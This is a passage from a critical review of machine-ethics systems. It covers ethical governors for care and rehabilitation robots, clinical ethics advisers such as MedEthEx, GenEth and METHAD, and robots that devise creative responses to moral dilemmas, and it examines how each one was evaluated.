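Patients with Parkinson's disease can lose control of their facial muscles, and their carers may misread the blank expression. *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Shim and Arkin, 2015) proposes a robot that protects the dignity of both patient and carer. In their design, one part of the robot looks for gaps between the patient's shame and the carer's empathy and responds with gestures. The ethical governor handles more extreme situations. It combines what the robot perceives with stored knowledge about the pair and checks whether either has broken a rule of acceptable conduct. If so, the robot intervenes with words and gestures.

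Shim reports that the researchers simulated the interventions with a humanoid robot, recorded them, and showed the videos to people aged 60 or over. They then interviewed these viewers about whether the robot's responses were appropriate. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* describes this research as an evaluation of healthcare robots assisting the carers of Parkinson's patients, which makes it sound as if patients had used the robots.

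The viewers could judge whether an interruption seemed tactful, but their answers can't show that the robot would notice a cruel remark in a real conversation, or that a carer it had rebuked would be kinder after it left the room. Shim also describes no comparison with a robot that stayed silent or simply suggested a break, so it is unclear how much the rules contributed to any approval.

*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) describes an eldercare robot in which an ethical principle determines the next action, a larger role than a governor has. The robot's perceptions feed a matrix of possible actions, and the principle selects the ethically preferable one. The work grew out of GenEth, the Andersons' program for learning principles from cases.

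Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report simulated and physical versions of their robot in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*. They say that principles of this kind help to ensure ethical behaviour and can also justify it. A physical version is better evidence than a worked example because the principle has to direct a working machine. But the abstract mentions no elderly participants and no comparison robot, such as one that gives the same reminders on a fixed timetable.

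### Nine rules for a rehabilitation robot

In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) present SLEEC@run.time, a governor that enforces SLEEC rules while a robot is working. They print the full set of rules, so readers can work out what the robot would do.

The imagined robot works in a rehabilitation centre with diabetic patients who must follow a strict diet and exercise programme. It demonstrates exercises, counts repetitions with a camera, delivers meals, and receives heart rate and glucose data from each patient's smartwatch. Nine rules limit how it does these things. Under one rule, when someone requests a patient's medical data, the robot shares it only if the patient has consented and the person asking is authorised. Otherwise, it refuses and explains why.

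Each rule begins with a condition and an obligation, here C₀ and O₀, and may continue with exceptions:

if C₀ then O₀, unless C₁, in which case O₁, unless C₂, in which case O₂

The software checks the exceptions from top to bottom, stops at the first one whose condition is false, and follows the last one that applied. Formally, it enforces Oᵢ when C₀, C₁, ..., Cᵢ are all true and Cᵢ₊₁ is false.

De Sanctis and colleagues' main example applies when a patient is not exercising during a training session. By default, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. The three exceptions are that the patient did too few repetitions, that the robot has already encouraged her, and that the exercises have caused her physical problems. The formula gives these results:

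| Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | Physical problems? | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Waits a minute, then shows the next exercise |
| Yes | No | Either | Encourages her |
| Yes | Yes | No | Asks her on its screen how she wants to continue |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspends the session and alerts a nurse |

If a patient hurts her knee halfway through a set, the robot will therefore encourage her before it calls a nurse. If she finishes the set despite the pain, it will show her another exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would not interrupt a session whenever a patient lost motivation. They say the robot's ordinary software, rather than its ethical rules, should handle severe physical problems.

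The governor runs in a loop. One component turns sensor data into true-or-false conditions, such as whether the room is too warm (26°C or above). A second passes these conditions to an executable model of the rules, which returns any obligations. A third translates the obligations into tasks, which the robot performs instead of what it had planned. Because the rules are separate from the robot's software, an operator can upload a new set while the robot is running.

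### Perfect compliance in 750 tests

De Sanctis and colleagues reviewed the rules and tested the software separately. To review the rules, they interviewed four academics one at a time, making revisions as they went. They recruited all four for their expertise in computing-related fields and their publications on SLEEC rules, not for clinical experience. The academics generally found the rules correct but asked for clarifications, and one proposed an additional rule for patients who complain of tiredness.

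The test used 750 cases with random values for the conditions in the rules. A program fed these values to the governor in place of the robot's perceptions, and the governor returned the expected obligation every time. Obligations reached the robot after 76.1 milliseconds on average, and within 93 milliseconds in 99% of measurements. Evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds of this, and the surrounding software caused most of the delay. With only nine rules, the delay would hardly matter to a patient waiting for a meal. Evaluation time grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses about quadruples it.

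The expected obligations came from the same rules and formula that the governor used. A score of 750 out of 750 therefore shows that the software applied the rules correctly, but does not test whether the rules are right. De Sanctis and colleagues nevertheless call the result evidence that the system effectively enforces ethical principles.

No patient took part. The team also demonstrated the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot, which showed an exercise and asked its user how to proceed. That prototype does not yet implement time limits, so it leaves out the rule's one-minute rest.

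The team also did not compare the governor with anything else. Its rules resemble the ready-made instructions that Rosas thought were enough for healthcare robots. The principles behind each rule, such as dignity and autonomy, are labels for the human reader, and the software never weighs one against another. An ordinary program with nested if-statements would give the same 750 answers. The governor's advantage over such a program, if it has one, is that people can inspect, check and replace its rules more easily. Researchers could test this by giving programmers both versions and measuring how long a change takes and how many mistakes they make.

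### A governor that reads sentences

A governor for robot arms from March 2026 takes almost the opposite approach. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* describes software that receives a written description of a task and either lets the arm perform it or moves the arm to a safe pose. The researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark. It estimates the probability *p* that a task is ethically unsafe, and the governor computes a risk score:

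R = 0.6*p* + 0.2(1 − max) + 0.2(variance)

Here "max" is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, and "variance" is the variance of those two numbers. The arm goes ahead if R is below a set threshold.

The second term sensibly raises the risk when the model is unsure. But the variance is highest when the model is sure, so the last two terms partly offset each other. Together they always add 0.05 to 0.10, which makes R little more than a rescaled *p*. The paper treats two clusters of scores, near 0.1 and 0.7, as a sign that the governor can separate routine tasks from hazardous ones. Any model that is nearly always confident would produce these clusters, whether or not it was right.

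This model was right on about 73% of the scenarios held back from training, compared with 54% for calling everything acceptable. It passed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable scenarios (33%) and stopped 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones (22%). A conservative safety filter, which is how the paper defends the model, should make more mistakes of the second kind than the first. The error measure on the held-back scenarios also rose from about 0.55 to 1.75 during training while the error on the training scenarios fell almost to zero, a typical sign that a model is memorising its examples.

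The robot arm existed only in simulation, and no users took part. Tasks that could cause physical harm consistently received high risk scores and triggered the safe pose. The paper also says the governor improved safety without significantly reducing efficiency, but gives no accident counts or task times, with or without the governor.

Although it is described as "neuro-symbolic", the published algorithm contains no explicit ethical rule apart from the threshold, so it is doubtful whether it is an ethical reasoner. Unlike SLEEC@run.time, it can respond to an unanticipated sentence, but nobody can work out in advance what it will decide.

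### From following rules to serving people

A robot that follows its rules perfectly will benefit its users only if it interprets the situation correctly, the rules cover that situation, and the actions they prescribe are good for the person concerned.

The tests mostly did not rely on the systems' own perception. The rescue robots received everyone's position from overhead cameras, and the researchers told them where the danger was. SLEEC@run.time received ready-made conditions as input, and the robot arm's governor received sentences. De Sanctis and colleagues deliberately kept the robot's perception from affecting their results. This was reasonable for testing the rule software, but a robot on a ward has to work out for itself whether a patient is resting or in pain.

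Small errors add up because the exercise rule requires the robot to observe three things: whether the patient is exercising, how many repetitions she has done, and whether she has physical problems. If the robot judged each correctly 95% of the time (a figure invented for illustration) and its errors were independent, it would get all three right in 0.95³, or about 86%, of cases. In the other 14%, it could act on a false description and still record perfect compliance. Not every such error would change its action, but overlooking an injury might.

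Frequent updating helps with some errors. A's consequence engine predicted that H would travel in a straight line, which it never quite did, but the engine made new predictions every half second, so they improved as A came closer. Updating would not have helped if A had had no information about the hole.

Missing rules are harder to detect. De Sanctis and colleagues define the robot's state as ethically respectful when no rule is triggered, assuming that the rules are complete. The software can check whether a rule is triggered, but not whether the rules are complete. For example, if a patient complains of being tired while exercising, one rule has the robot encourage her, unless she prefers to exercise in silence, in which case it does nothing. But these patients are diabetic, and tiredness during exercise can be a sign of low blood sugar. The smartwatch measures glucose, but this rule doesn't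 take the reading into account, an omission that a diabetes nurse would probably have noticed.

The way exceptions work can also produce surprising results. If a patient isn't ready to eat at mealtime, the robot reminds her to. The exceptions, in order, are that she is asleep (wake her gently), that she is in REM sleep (let her sleep and inform a nurse) and that she is at risk of hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar (alert a nurse). Because the software reaches an exception only when all the earlier conditions are true, the last one applies only to a patient in REM sleep. If she is at the same risk but awake, she gets a reminder to eat. She might still get help, because the robot's general health monitoring can also alert staff to abnormal readings.

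The rule for starting a session may contain a mistake. It covers a patient who wants privacy in a room that is too warm. As printed, it requires the robot to ask whether it may leave the door open, unless it has not asked, in which case it should do nothing. The robot would then never ask for the first time, so the session would never start. The last exception should presumably read "unless it has already asked", and the slip may be only in the printed version. The 750 tests could not have caught the mistake because they assigned every condition at random. In some cases, the input would have indicated that the robot had asked for permission when no robot had asked anything.

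These faults can all be repaired, and publishing the rules makes it possible to find them. This is an advantage of explicit rules, because an equivalent fault in DistilBERT would be much harder to find. But patients benefit only if someone with the right knowledge inspects the rules.

Experts may also disagree about what a rule is for. Two of De Sanctis and colleagues' reviewers thought that withholding medical data unless the patient consents protected her autonomy, while another saw it as a legal requirement. The team sided with the single expert. The robot does the same thing either way, but the disagreement would matter if a patient's wishes conflicted with the law.

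People agree more on some questions than HERA's lying dilemma might suggest. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) surveyed ethics experts and ordinary adults about a robot that helps an older adult sort pills or plays a game with a child. The experts applied utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, virtue ethics and the ethics of care. When the older adult and the child were both performing badly, the ordinary adults, and the experts applying most of these approaches, were cautious about deception in the riskier pill-sorting task. A rule against lying about medication might therefore have broad support, but a survey can't show whether it would make patients take their pills more reliably.

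In other cases, developers may prefer to let each community set its own rules. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants (2024)* proposes a governor that people can tune to the place where the robot works, and demonstrates it on a simulated eldercare robot. A rehabilitation centre, for example, could adjust how strongly its robot urges patients to exercise. The centre would still have to decide who tunes the robot when a patient wants to rest and her physiotherapist wants her to carry on.

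## Do ethical reasoners improve ethical decisions in healthcare?

Hospital staff often disagree about whether to go along with a patient who refuses a treatment or insists on one. A mild example is a patient who wants to rest when her physiotherapist wants her to carry on. Many hospitals have ethics committees or consultants for the harder cases, and several research teams have written programs that offer similar advice. A member of staff enters the facts of a case, and the program recommends an option, which the staff are free to ignore.

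### MedEthEx and a refused antibiotic

*MedEthEx* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a prototype that advises healthcare workers on one kind of decision, whether to accept a patient's refusal of beneficial treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The program scores both options on three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harming the patient and to benefit the patient. The duties come from Beauchamp and Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, an influential textbook that also includes a fourth, justice. Each score runs from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction.

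Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure his infection, and he will probably die without it. In one version of the case, he has an irrational fear of medicines, perhaps because a relative died shortly after taking one. In the other, his long-standing religious beliefs forbid him to take medicine.

| Option | Autonomy | Avoiding harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | −1 | +2 | +2 |
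| Accept a refusal based on fear | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Accept a refusal based on religion | +2 | −2 | −2 |

The program subtracts the scores for accepting from the scores for trying again. For the frightened patient, the differences are −2 for autonomy, +4 for avoiding harm and +4 for benefit. For the religious patient, they are −3, +4 and +4. MedEthEx's rule favours trying again if

autonomy difference ≥ −2, and either harm difference ≥ 1 or benefit difference ≥ 3

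Under this rule, staff should challenge a refusal only if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would cause some harm or forgo a large benefit. The nurse should therefore talk to the frightened patient again but accept the religious patient's refusal.

MedEthEx learned this rule from examples by inductive logic programming, which searches for a rule that covers every example in which experts preferred an option and none in which they rejected it. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) treat agreement with expert ethicists' intuitions as a mark of a good ethical theory. They trained the program on four of the 18 possible cases (two levels of autonomy × three of harm × three of benefit), and ethicists agreed with its answers to the other 14.

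The test cases were separate from the training cases, unlike in some later projects, but each was a combination of three numbers rather than an account of a patient. According to the rule, the right answer is "accept" in 11 of the 18 cases, so a program that always accepted refusals would score 61%.

A single point on the autonomy scale also separates the two patients. The difficult part at the bedside is that somebody has to judge whether fear has made a man's refusal less than fully autonomous. Once a nurse has chosen a 1 or a 2, she can apply the rule without a computer. Nobody tested whether MedEthEx helps with that judgment. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, MedEthEx's designers built it as a proof of concept and never tried it in practice with human users.

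### GenEth and its five ethicists

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to any dilemma with two possible actions. An ethicist enters a case, lists its ethically relevant features, rates how strongly each is present, and picks the better action. GenEth starts with a principle so general that it approves every choice, then raises the principle's minimum values until it rejects all the wrong choices and still approves all the right ones. If raising them would also reject a right choice, the program adds an alternative clause.

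The program also flags a contradiction when the ethicist gives opposite answers to two cases with identical scores. The ethicist must then withdraw an answer, add a feature that separates the cases or use a finer scale. This could be useful even to people who don't want a machine's advice, because it makes them say how the cases differ.

The Andersons tested GenEth's principles with 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains. Two were medical: reminding patients to take medication, and MedEthEx's problem of whether to challenge a patient's refusal of treatment. The others were search and rescue and assisted driving. About 60% of the questions were training cases. Five ethicists each answered all 28 questions, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) agreed with the system.

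One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with GenEth on every question. The other four agreed with it on 95 of their 112 answers, or 85%. The headline figure also includes cases the program had already learned, but only the new cases test whether its principles generalise.

A majority of the ethicists supported the system on all 28 questions, which the Andersons take as evidence of consensus. Their totals suggest a weaker conclusion. The 17 disagreements fell on 11 questions, and no question had more than two, since three would have been a majority. Five questions must therefore have had one dissenter and six must have had two. On the six questions with two dissenters, the outside ethicists split two against two, and the majority depended on the project's own ethicist.

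That ethicist gave the same answers as GenEth throughout, so the outsiders also agreed with this one ethicist 85% of the time. GenEth had evidently captured the ethicist's judgment well, including on new cases. Assuming each question had two possible answers, the outsiders agreed with one another only 77% of the time, so no program could have scored much closer to 100%.

The ethicists disagreed most about the refusal of treatment. The Andersons reply that people are also least likely to use an autonomous system there, because the subject is so sensitive, and that the ethicists agreed more about medication reminders, rescue and driving. This is consistent with their view that machines should not decide where ethicists disagree. But that restriction makes an adviser on treatment decisions less useful, because staff don't need advice about cases on which everyone agrees.

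They also think that rewording the questions to point more clearly at the ethical features would raise the score. It probably would, but patients don't point out the ethical features of what they say, so the reworded test would be even less like what a nurse has to do.

### Can weights replace a rule?

Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, tried something simpler. Their reasoner scores an action on the same three duties, from −1 to 1, and adds the scores up with fixed weights:

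morality = 1 × autonomy + 0.74 × avoiding harm + 0.52 × benefit

They chose the weights by hand to reflect the priorities in the Andersons' rule. They took the cases and correct answers from a 1989 book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. The scores for the refused antibiotic are half those in the table above. For the frightened patient, trying again gets −0.5 + 0.74 + 0.52 = 0.76 and accepting the refusal gets −0.76, so the reasoner recommends trying again.

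For the religious patient, accepting scores 1 − 0.74 − 0.52 = −0.26 and trying again still scores 0.76, so the sum gives the wrong answer. Pontier and Hoorn added a rule that gives 2 extra points to any action that fully respects autonomy, which raises the score for accepting to about 1.7. They acknowledge that without this rule the reasoner would have challenged the patient.

Better weights would not have removed the need for it. In their paper on GenEth, the Andersons mention an earlier proof that weights alone can't capture how these duties interact. A short version for this case uses *a* as the weight for autonomy and *n* as the weight for avoiding harm. Staff should challenge a partly autonomous refusal that would cause even mild harm, which on this scale requires *n* > *a*. But they should accept a fully autonomous refusal that would cause severe harm, which requires 1.5*a* > 2*n*.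 No positive weights satisfy both conditions.

With the extra rule, the reasoner matched the experts' answers in the cases Pontier and Hoorn describe, though sometimes narrowly. In one case, a man has a large but harmless growth on his face that has damaged his career and social life. He refuses simple, safe surgery because he is convinced he is fated to be an outcast. The reasoner scores trying again to change his mind only a few hundredths of a point higher than accepting his refusal. If benefit had a weight of 0.49 instead of 0.52, accepting his refusal would score higher.

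The formula gives a different answer from the Andersons' rule in one of the 18 combinations of scores. In that case, a patient's refusal is not fully autonomous, and accepting it would do mild harm but lose no benefit. The rule calls for talking to the patient again, but the formula scores that lower (−0.13) than accepting the refusal (+0.13). None of the six cases in the paper has this combination, so they could not reveal the error.

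Pontier and Hoorn designed the reasoner around the consensus it was supposed to reproduce, and they had no separate test set. Their results are a useful check on the arithmetic, but they don't support the claim in the paper's title.

Pontier also worked on a related system that deals with one weakness of these programs, which is that a single score for autonomy doesn't separate two senses of the word. *Moral Coppélia*, by Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, distinguishes self-determination from the ability to make a meaningful choice. A patient may be free to refuse treatment but too ill to make much sense of the choice.

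### METHAD and 69 textbook cases

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD, a program designed to advise on a wider range of dilemmas. It covers questions such as whether a minor may consent, when to withdraw treatment and how to respond to a request for futile treatment. It can only recommend for or against a medical intervention, so it can't advise on the many other matters that people bring to clinical ethicists.

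METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, which is a small network of named nodes joined by weighted arrows. Some nodes stand for facts about the case, such as whether the patient is an adult. Others stand for autonomy, beneficence (doing good) and non-maleficence (avoiding harm), and one gives the recommendation. At each step, every node takes a new value:

new value of node *i* = *f*(sum over all nodes *j* of *w*ⱼᵢ × value of *j*)

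Here *w*ⱼᵢ is the strength of the arrow from *j* to *i*, and *f* is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The program repeats this calculation until the values settle. A final value of 0 is a strong recommendation against the intervention, and 1 is a strong recommendation in favour.

The team set the weights with a genetic algorithm, which starts with random sets of weights, keeps those whose recommendations come closest to the known answers, and combines and mutates them over many generations. The researchers preferred this kind of map to logical rules because rules treat statements as either true or false, while ethics committees discuss matters of degree. They preferred it to a deep neural network because people can see what each node in the map means and check whether the weights look sensible. The finished map has just 21 nodes and 54 arrows.

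METHAD's users enter about 20 facts. They estimate how much the treatment could lengthen or improve the patient's life, how likely that benefit is, and what harm the treatment might do. They use a slider to record whether the patient would prefer a longer life or a better one. They also answer questions about the patient's decision-making capacity, how well any advance directive fits the situation, and how much a relative or other representative knows about the patient's wishes. If nobody knows what the patient would want, METHAD is supposed to rely on benefit and harm alone.

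Meier and colleagues collected 69 cases from published casebooks. Many of the books suggested an answer, and where they didn't, the team's own ethicists specified what an ethics committee would most likely decide. They then trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, using three splits and training ten models on each. They counted any recommendation of 0.5 or more as approval.

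METHAD agreed with the expected answer in 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases. Its accuracy varied a good deal between types of case:

| Type of case | Cases | Agreement in training | Agreement in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and adult consent | 13 | 97% | 75% |
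| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |

The 75% is the most important figure because METHAD had not seen those cases. With only 69 cases, it is imprecise, and a simple margin of error runs from about 65% to 85%. The three mental health cases are too few to support conclusions about psychiatry, so perhaps nobody should use METHAD there yet. Meier and colleagues say they would need hundreds more cases to make the recommendations robust.

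The paper doesn't report how many of the expected answers favoured intervention, so readers can't compare the 75% with the score of a program that recommended every treatment. The cut-off at 0.5 also means that some large errors count as correct and some small ones count as wrong. A recommendation of 0.55 is correct when the expected answer is 1.0, but 0.45 is wrong when the expected answer is 0.6.

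More worryingly, an early version of METHAD erred when fully competent patients refused very beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses refusing blood transfusions. Its score for treating them against their will was 0.3 to 0.6 too high. In many of its training cases, a large benefit with few side effects called for treatment, and it had not learned that a competent refusal overrides this. The team reduced the error by adding altered copies of cases in which autonomy decides the matter.

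The 92% for refusals in the table is probably partly due to that repair. If so, it is less independent than it looks, because the developers had already seen METHAD's errors and adjusted the training in response. They also don't say whether they kept all the altered copies of a case together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, METHAD may have been trained on near-duplicates of some test cases.

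MedEthEx's one-sentence rule always gets the Jehovah's Witness case right. METHAD handles more kinds of case, but it has to learn the most settled principle in medical ethics from examples, and as this failure shows, nothing in its design guarantees that it will always apply that principle. A hospital could add a fixed rule that the program never recommends treating a competent adult against her will. Pontier and Hoorn had to add the same rule to their system ten years earlier.

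### What ethicists object to

In *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, a commentary in the journal that published METHAD, Coin and Dubljević (2022) argue that many of the inputs are subjective, so METHAD's advice will depend on who is using it. One doctor could rate a confused patient "marginally capable" and another could rate the same patient "moderately capable". This objection seems right, and a hospital could easily test it by asking 20 members of staff to code the same case notes and comparing the recommendations. Until someone does, METHAD's 75% figure applies only to cases coded by its own developers.

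Meier and colleagues partly anticipated this. In their original article, they accept that people can interpret some facts of a case differently, and say that whoever enters the data must take care to avoid bias. They also designed the questions so that patients could help answer them. This is sensible for rating a patient's quality of life, which outsiders often underestimate, but it can't settle whether she has the capacity to decide.

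Coin and Dubljević also object that METHAD has no neutral midpoint, which they say biases it towards intervention. The missing midpoint is a fault, but it doesn't obviously create that bias, because a cut-off at 0.5 treats the two sides almost equally. Their other explanation is better, which is that METHAD may give consequences too much weight because it counts them twice, as benefits and as harms, and leaves out fairness. The early results for Jehovah's Witnesses fit this explanation.

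METHAD outputs a number instead of a yes or no, which Meier and colleagues say draws attention to borderline cases that need more scrutiny. They could go further and have it give no recommendation when the number is between, say, 0.4 and 0.6. It would then give recommendations in fewer cases, and its developers could report its accuracy in those cases.

The commentators prefer their own approach, which evaluates the agent, the deed and the consequences separately and gives each a neutral value when information is missing. They would start with situations where all three evaluations agree, and they plan to test the ratings with different groups of people, in more than one language and in virtual reality. This is a good plan for testing inputs. But their commentary contains no results showing that their model gives better clinical advice than METHAD, and staff rarely need advice when the three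 evaluations agree.

*Automating Justice* (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022) focuses on the missing fourth principle, justice. Meier and colleagues left it out because theories of fair distribution conflict and national health systems follow different ones. They add that distributive justice seldom matters much in discussions of an individual patient, and they leave the user to decide whether, for example, a treatment costs too much. Rahimzadeh and colleagues reply that social and economic circumstances can't be separated from the other facts of a case, and that a program that ignores justice is unethical.

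Their conclusion is too strong if it means that an adviser must ration treatment, because a doctor working out whether a dying man wants a ventilator doesn't need a theory of health spending. But their concern also applies to patients' preferences, which injustice can shape. A patient with poor insurance may refuse treatment because she can't afford it, and METHAD, which leaves out justice, would record this as her wish.

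They also worry that some people will rely too much on such a system's advice, and they cite evidence that people cling to the first piece of information they get. If so, keeping a human in charge would be a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the doctor who makes the final decision has already seen METHAD's number. They reject Meier and colleagues' suggestion that machines might one day replace human ethical judgment in some settings, such as emergencies with too many decisions for people to make.

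Rahimzadeh and colleagues help to develop a system that supports committees in deciding who may use genetic data. It turns the terms of the donors' consent into standard, machine-readable categories, so that similar requests get similar treatment and rejected applicants can see why they were turned down. They argue that automation is most justified where a decision rests on correct procedure or compliance with rules. Decisions about data access fit this description much better than the leukaemia case in the METHAD paper, in which parents want to stop their ten-year-old's chemotherapy because they can't bear to watch its side effects.

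In a commentary printed alongside that of Rahimzadeh and colleagues, Aurelia Sauerbrei and her co-authors make a more basic complaint. They call METHAD an example of "technical sweetness", meaning that its makers built it because the problem was attractive, without first asking what good it would do. They wonder what the benefit would be even in the best case. Meier and colleagues name some uses, including training medical students and giving informal guidance to families whose cases never reach a committee. These suggestions are reasonable, but the article offers no evidence that students learn more or that families feel better informed.

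Meier and colleagues later published a reply. Its abstract on PhilArchive divides the commentaries into those that criticize how the team developed METHAD and those that address the broader question of whether anyone should use such systems. The two issues are more closely connected than this division suggests, because whether a hospital should use METHAD depends partly on how often it is wrong and what staff do when it is.

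### Why agreement is not better care

Doctors can often confirm a diagnosis later, with a biopsy or by seeing whether the treatment works, but there is no comparable way to confirm an ethicist's answer. This weakens one possible defence of these programs, that an adviser doesn't have to reason like an ethicist as long as it reaches the right answer. Tod Chambers, another commentator on METHAD, raises the comparison with diagnosis, where a patient may not care what kind of intelligence worked out the cause of her symptoms. Meier and colleagues accept that even a committee's decisions are not morally objective, and say that METHAD is meant to reproduce what committees typically recommend.

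An adviser that perfectly reproduces ethics committees' decisions can't improve on them, but it might be faster, cheaper or available at night. Whether that would help patients depends on whether the committees help them, and there is little evidence on the effects of human ethicists. *Medical Ethics Advisor*, a Relias Media newsletter for the profession, says that hospitals need to show that outcomes were better with an ethics consultation than they would have been without one, but that the data are often lacking.

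The best-known exception is a trial by Schneiderman, Gilmer and colleagues (2003), *Effect of Ethics Consultations on Nonbeneficial Life-Sustaining Treatments in the Intensive Care Setting*. It included 551 patients in seven American hospitals. When a patient's treatment led to a conflict over values, the researchers randomly assigned the patient to either an offer of an ethics consultation or usual care.

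Mortality did not differ significantly between the groups. Among patients who died before leaving hospital, those in the consultation group spent on average 2.95 fewer days in hospital, 1.44 fewer days in intensive care and 1.7 fewer days on a ventilator. Of the staff, patients and relatives who gave their opinion, 87% found the consultations helpful.

This is much better evidence than an agreement score because it concerns what happened to patients. The researchers assumed that extra days on a ventilator before death would have been a burden without benefit. If so, fewer days is an improvement, though a family that wanted more time might disagree. The similar mortality makes it less likely that the consultations reduced ventilator days by letting patients die who would otherwise have recovered.

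A second trial was less encouraging. In *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU* (Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues, 2014), ethicists at one hospital automatically became involved once a patient had been in intensive care for five days, but there was no significant reduction in length of stay. Perhaps consultation helps mainly when a conflict already exists. In any case, involving ethicists doesn't by itself improve outcomes, so we can't assume that a program imitating them would.

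Even the positive result would not apply to METHAD. An ethics consultant meets the family, finds out what they have misunderstood, and gets doctors and relatives to talk to each other. Any of these may have shortened the stays in Schneiderman and colleagues' trial. METHAD only supplies a recommendation. A staff member must first find out the patient's wishes, and doing that carefully might resolve the conflict before METHAD is used.

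A trial could separate these effects by comparing usual care, a human consultation, and a structured conversation based on METHAD's questions, with and without its recommendation at the end. If the structured conversation worked equally well with and without the recommendation, the benefit would come from the questions, which the hospital could use on paper. The researchers would also need to record staff's decisions before and after they saw the recommendation, particularly in cases where METHAD was wrong.

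None of the published evaluations of these four programs included a clinician making a decision with the program's help, so they couldn't show whether staff would make fewer mistakes or simply different ones. IEAI's project page, *METHAD*, describes a plan to test the prototype on new but similar cases and compare its answers with expert judgments, which is again an agreement test. A systematic review in BMC Medical Ethics, *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, lists METHAD as implemented, but only as a "proof of concept". Meier and colleagues say that larger clinical trials would have to show whether METHAD asks for the right information, and that they don't intend anyone to use it unsupervised in the foreseeable future.

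## Do ethical reasoners help computational creativity?

METHAD can recommend for or against a treatment, but it can't suggest an option that nobody entered. A human ethicist can, and might propose a short trial of the treatment or ask the patient's sister to talk to him. A few researchers have tried to give machines some of this ability, which connects ethical reasoners to computational creativity, the study and building of software whose behaviour or products observers would call creative.

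People claim both that an ethical reasoner helps a machine find new ways out of a moral problem and that ethical criteria make creative software, such as a story generator, better at its job. These claims need separate evidence, because a robot could find a kind alternative to lying and still tell dull stories.

### Changing the problem

In their earlier studies with Immanuel, Lindner and colleagues noticed that some participants rejected both of the options they were given. One hoped that the robot in the coal mine could tell someone about the runaway train, who could then warn the miner. *Perception of Creative Responses to Moral Dilemmas by a Conversational Robot* (2019) takes such answers seriously. It argues that a moral dilemma is often more a burden that society's failures have put on one person than a puzzle for that person to solve. In its example, Heinz must either steal a medicine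 or let his sick wife die, and a creative response is that everyone should have health insurance.

To let a robot respond in this way, the researchers described dilemmas as planning problems. A planning problem has a starting state, a goal, actions the robot can take, and events that happen by themselves at set times. In the new model of Mr Smith's case, he starts unmotivated and unhealthy. The action "lie" motivates him, and the event "improve" then makes him healthy if he is motivated. Lying is worth −1, health +3 and ill health −3. The new model omits the false belief, which had the negative value in HERA's original model, and gives a negative value to the lie itself.

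The researchers judge plans by three principles:

- The **deontological principle** permits a plan if none of its actions has a negative value.
- The **utilitarian principle** permits a plan if no reachable state is better than the one it ends in.
- The **Asimovian principle** forbids a plan that ends with something bad if another plan would have avoided that bad thing.

The robot applies one of these principles to every listed plan. If the principle permits a plan, the robot says it will carry out that plan. If the principle permits none, a fatalistic robot says it may as well do anything, while a creative robot moves to an altered version of the situation in which some plan is permissible. The alteration may add an action, postpone an event (a slower train leaves time for a rescue), add a new fact such as health insurance, or change how good or bad something is.

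For Mr Smith, the alteration adds a "remind" action, in which the robot reminds him how great life is with his grandchildren. This action motivates him just as the lie did, but has a value of 0.

### Would the robot ever think of the grandchildren?

Somebody on the team thought of the grandchildren, because the robot would not do so by itself. Lindner and colleagues say that a person has to model both the original situation and the creative one by hand, and they leave automatic generation to future research. The software can then confirm that reminding Mr Smith is permissible.

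The procedure also looks for alternatives too rarely, because it does so only when the principle forbids every listed plan. The researchers' own verdicts show that this happens in just one of their three dilemmas, the coal mine, and under one principle. There, the Asimovian principle forbids switching the train because one miner dies who would otherwise live, and forbids doing nothing because four die who could have lived. In Mr Smith's case, each principle permits at least one of the two listed plans, lying or not lying, so a robot following the procedure would pick one of those and never consider the alternative involving the grandchildren.

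This would usually happen in other dilemmas too. The deontological principle judges only actions, so it permits doing nothing whenever that is an option. The utilitarian principle permits any plan that leads to the best reachable state, and a dilemma will usually include such a plan. The robot will search for a new option only under a principle that can forbid all the existing ones. People look for better options even when some are already permitted, as did the participant who wanted to warn the miner. It would be more useful for the robot to start searching whenever the best permitted plan still does some harm.

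The table applies the definitions to a version of the dilemma in which the robot considers the reminder anyway. Lindner and colleagues give the verdicts on lying and doing nothing for the original dilemma, and adding the reminder does not change them.

| Plan | Deontological | Utilitarian | Asimovian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | forbids | permits | permits |
| Do nothing | permits | forbids | forbids |
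| Remind him of his grandchildren | permits | permits | permits |

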